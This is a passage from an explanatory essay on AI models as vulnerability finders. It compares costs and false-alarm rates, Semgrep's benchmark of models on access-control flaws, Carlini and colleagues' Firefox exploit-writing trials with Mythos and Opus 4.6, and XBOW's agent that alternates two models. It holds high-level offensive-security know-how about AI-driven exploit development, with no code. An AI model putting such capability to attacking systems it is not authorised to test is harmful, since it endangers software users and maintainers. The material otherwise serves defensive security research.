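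A cheap model can find real flaws at a lower cost per flaw than a strong one, but only if something removes most of its false reports before people check them. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a report costs $100. A cheap scan costs $100 and produces 300 reports, of which ten are real. A strong model's search costs $10,000 and produces 20 reports, of which 16 are real. Including checking, each real flaw costs $3,010 with the cheap scan and $750 with the strong model. If a filter cuts the cheap scan's reports to 50 without losing any real ones, its cost falls to $510 per flaw plus the price of the filtering.

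The kind of false alarm has also changed. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all, and one as completely wrong. Most of the reports described something real but overstated its importance. Stenberg adds that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but the volume of accurate ones had brought the maintainers close to their limit. A search that maximizes the number of valid finds can still waste people's time if most of them are trivial.

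### Where cheap breadth helps

The two sides of the Mythos dispute were partly measuring different tasks. A security search involves choosing where to look, recognizing a flaw, confirming it is real and, for an attacker, exploiting it.

Cheap models help most by removing the need to choose where to look, because they can read all the code. They also help recognize some flaws, particularly over several runs, but the OpenBSD results show that subtler flaws are beyond their ability.

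Price and reputation are poor guides to how well a model finds flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tests models on one type of web flaw, which lets users access data they should not see. Mythos found 13.9% of the known flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5% at $3.35 a run. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7% at 17 cents a run.

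There are reasons to be cautious about those figures. Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others. Semgrep also reports that another model, GLM 5.2, found a larger share of the flaws than Mythos, but its cost figures imply that GLM 5.2 found about 19 real flaws, one fewer than Mythos. The clearest result is that performance depends on the harness, meaning the prompts and tools around a model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three harnesses as in the worst. Semgrep sells such a harness, but the finding agrees with Fort's and clearbluejar's experience.

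False alarms have to be caught at the confirmation stage, where a reliable test can help more than a better model. For memory errors, a standard tool detects the fault when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues used it to check 112 bugs that the older Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. With such a test, a weak model's wrong guesses waste little more than computing time. Fort's and Semgrep's models only read the code, so their mistakes passed to the next stage.

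Ability matters most in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. They repeated the experiment with Mythos, which succeeded 181 times. If the two models made a similar number of attempts, it would take about 90 tries by Opus to match one by Mythos. Fort guessed that Mythos cost five times as much per word processed, so the price of one Mythos try would buy only about five Opus tries.

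The gap was smaller for just crashing programs. In one run on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source software, Mythos produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, against roughly 250 to 275 for each of two earlier Claude models. It also took full control of ten programs, and the earlier models took control of none. Epoch AI likewise concludes that Mythos was a clear advance in exploitation. It is less certain about the advance in discovery, because Anthropic's programme also sharply increased spending on searches, but it says Mythos produced fewer false positives.

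### Two models in one agent

The comparisons so far add up what separate searchers found, but XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, combined two models in a single search. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes an agent that had at most 80 steps to find a flaw in part of a website. At each step, the program chose at random between Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models worked in the same conversation, and each treated the other's earlier steps as its own.

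The table shows how often at least one of two agents solved a task:

| First agent | Second agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 46.4% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet | 57.5% |
| Sonnet | Gemini | 57.2% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 68.8% |

Running Sonnet and Gemini separately was no better than running Sonnet twice. Gemini's different strengths only offset its lower success rate. Mixing the models within each agent, with the same limit on steps, raised the result by 11 points.

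Ziegler's explanation is that a task may need several ideas, some of which come easily to one model and some to the other. Suppose a task needs two ideas. At each step, one model has a 5% chance of producing the first and a 0.1% chance of producing the second, and the other model's chances are reversed. Either model alone would produce both ideas within 80 steps in about 8% of runs, so if each ran separately, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time. A single agent that used each model for 40 of the 80 steps would succeed in 77% of runs. In Bhatt and colleagues' mixed Go-Explore team, by contrast, one member produced all the verified attacks.

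XBOW has an interest in promoting its methods, and Ziegler does not say how many tasks the comparison used, but the pattern across pairs of models is still informative. The gain from mixing models was largest for Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini, whose success on individual tasks was least correlated. Pairs from the same company did only as well as the average of their two models. Mixtures worked better when they relied more on the stronger model, and a much weaker partner could make the agent worse than the stronger model alone, because each step the partner took left one fewer for the stronger model.
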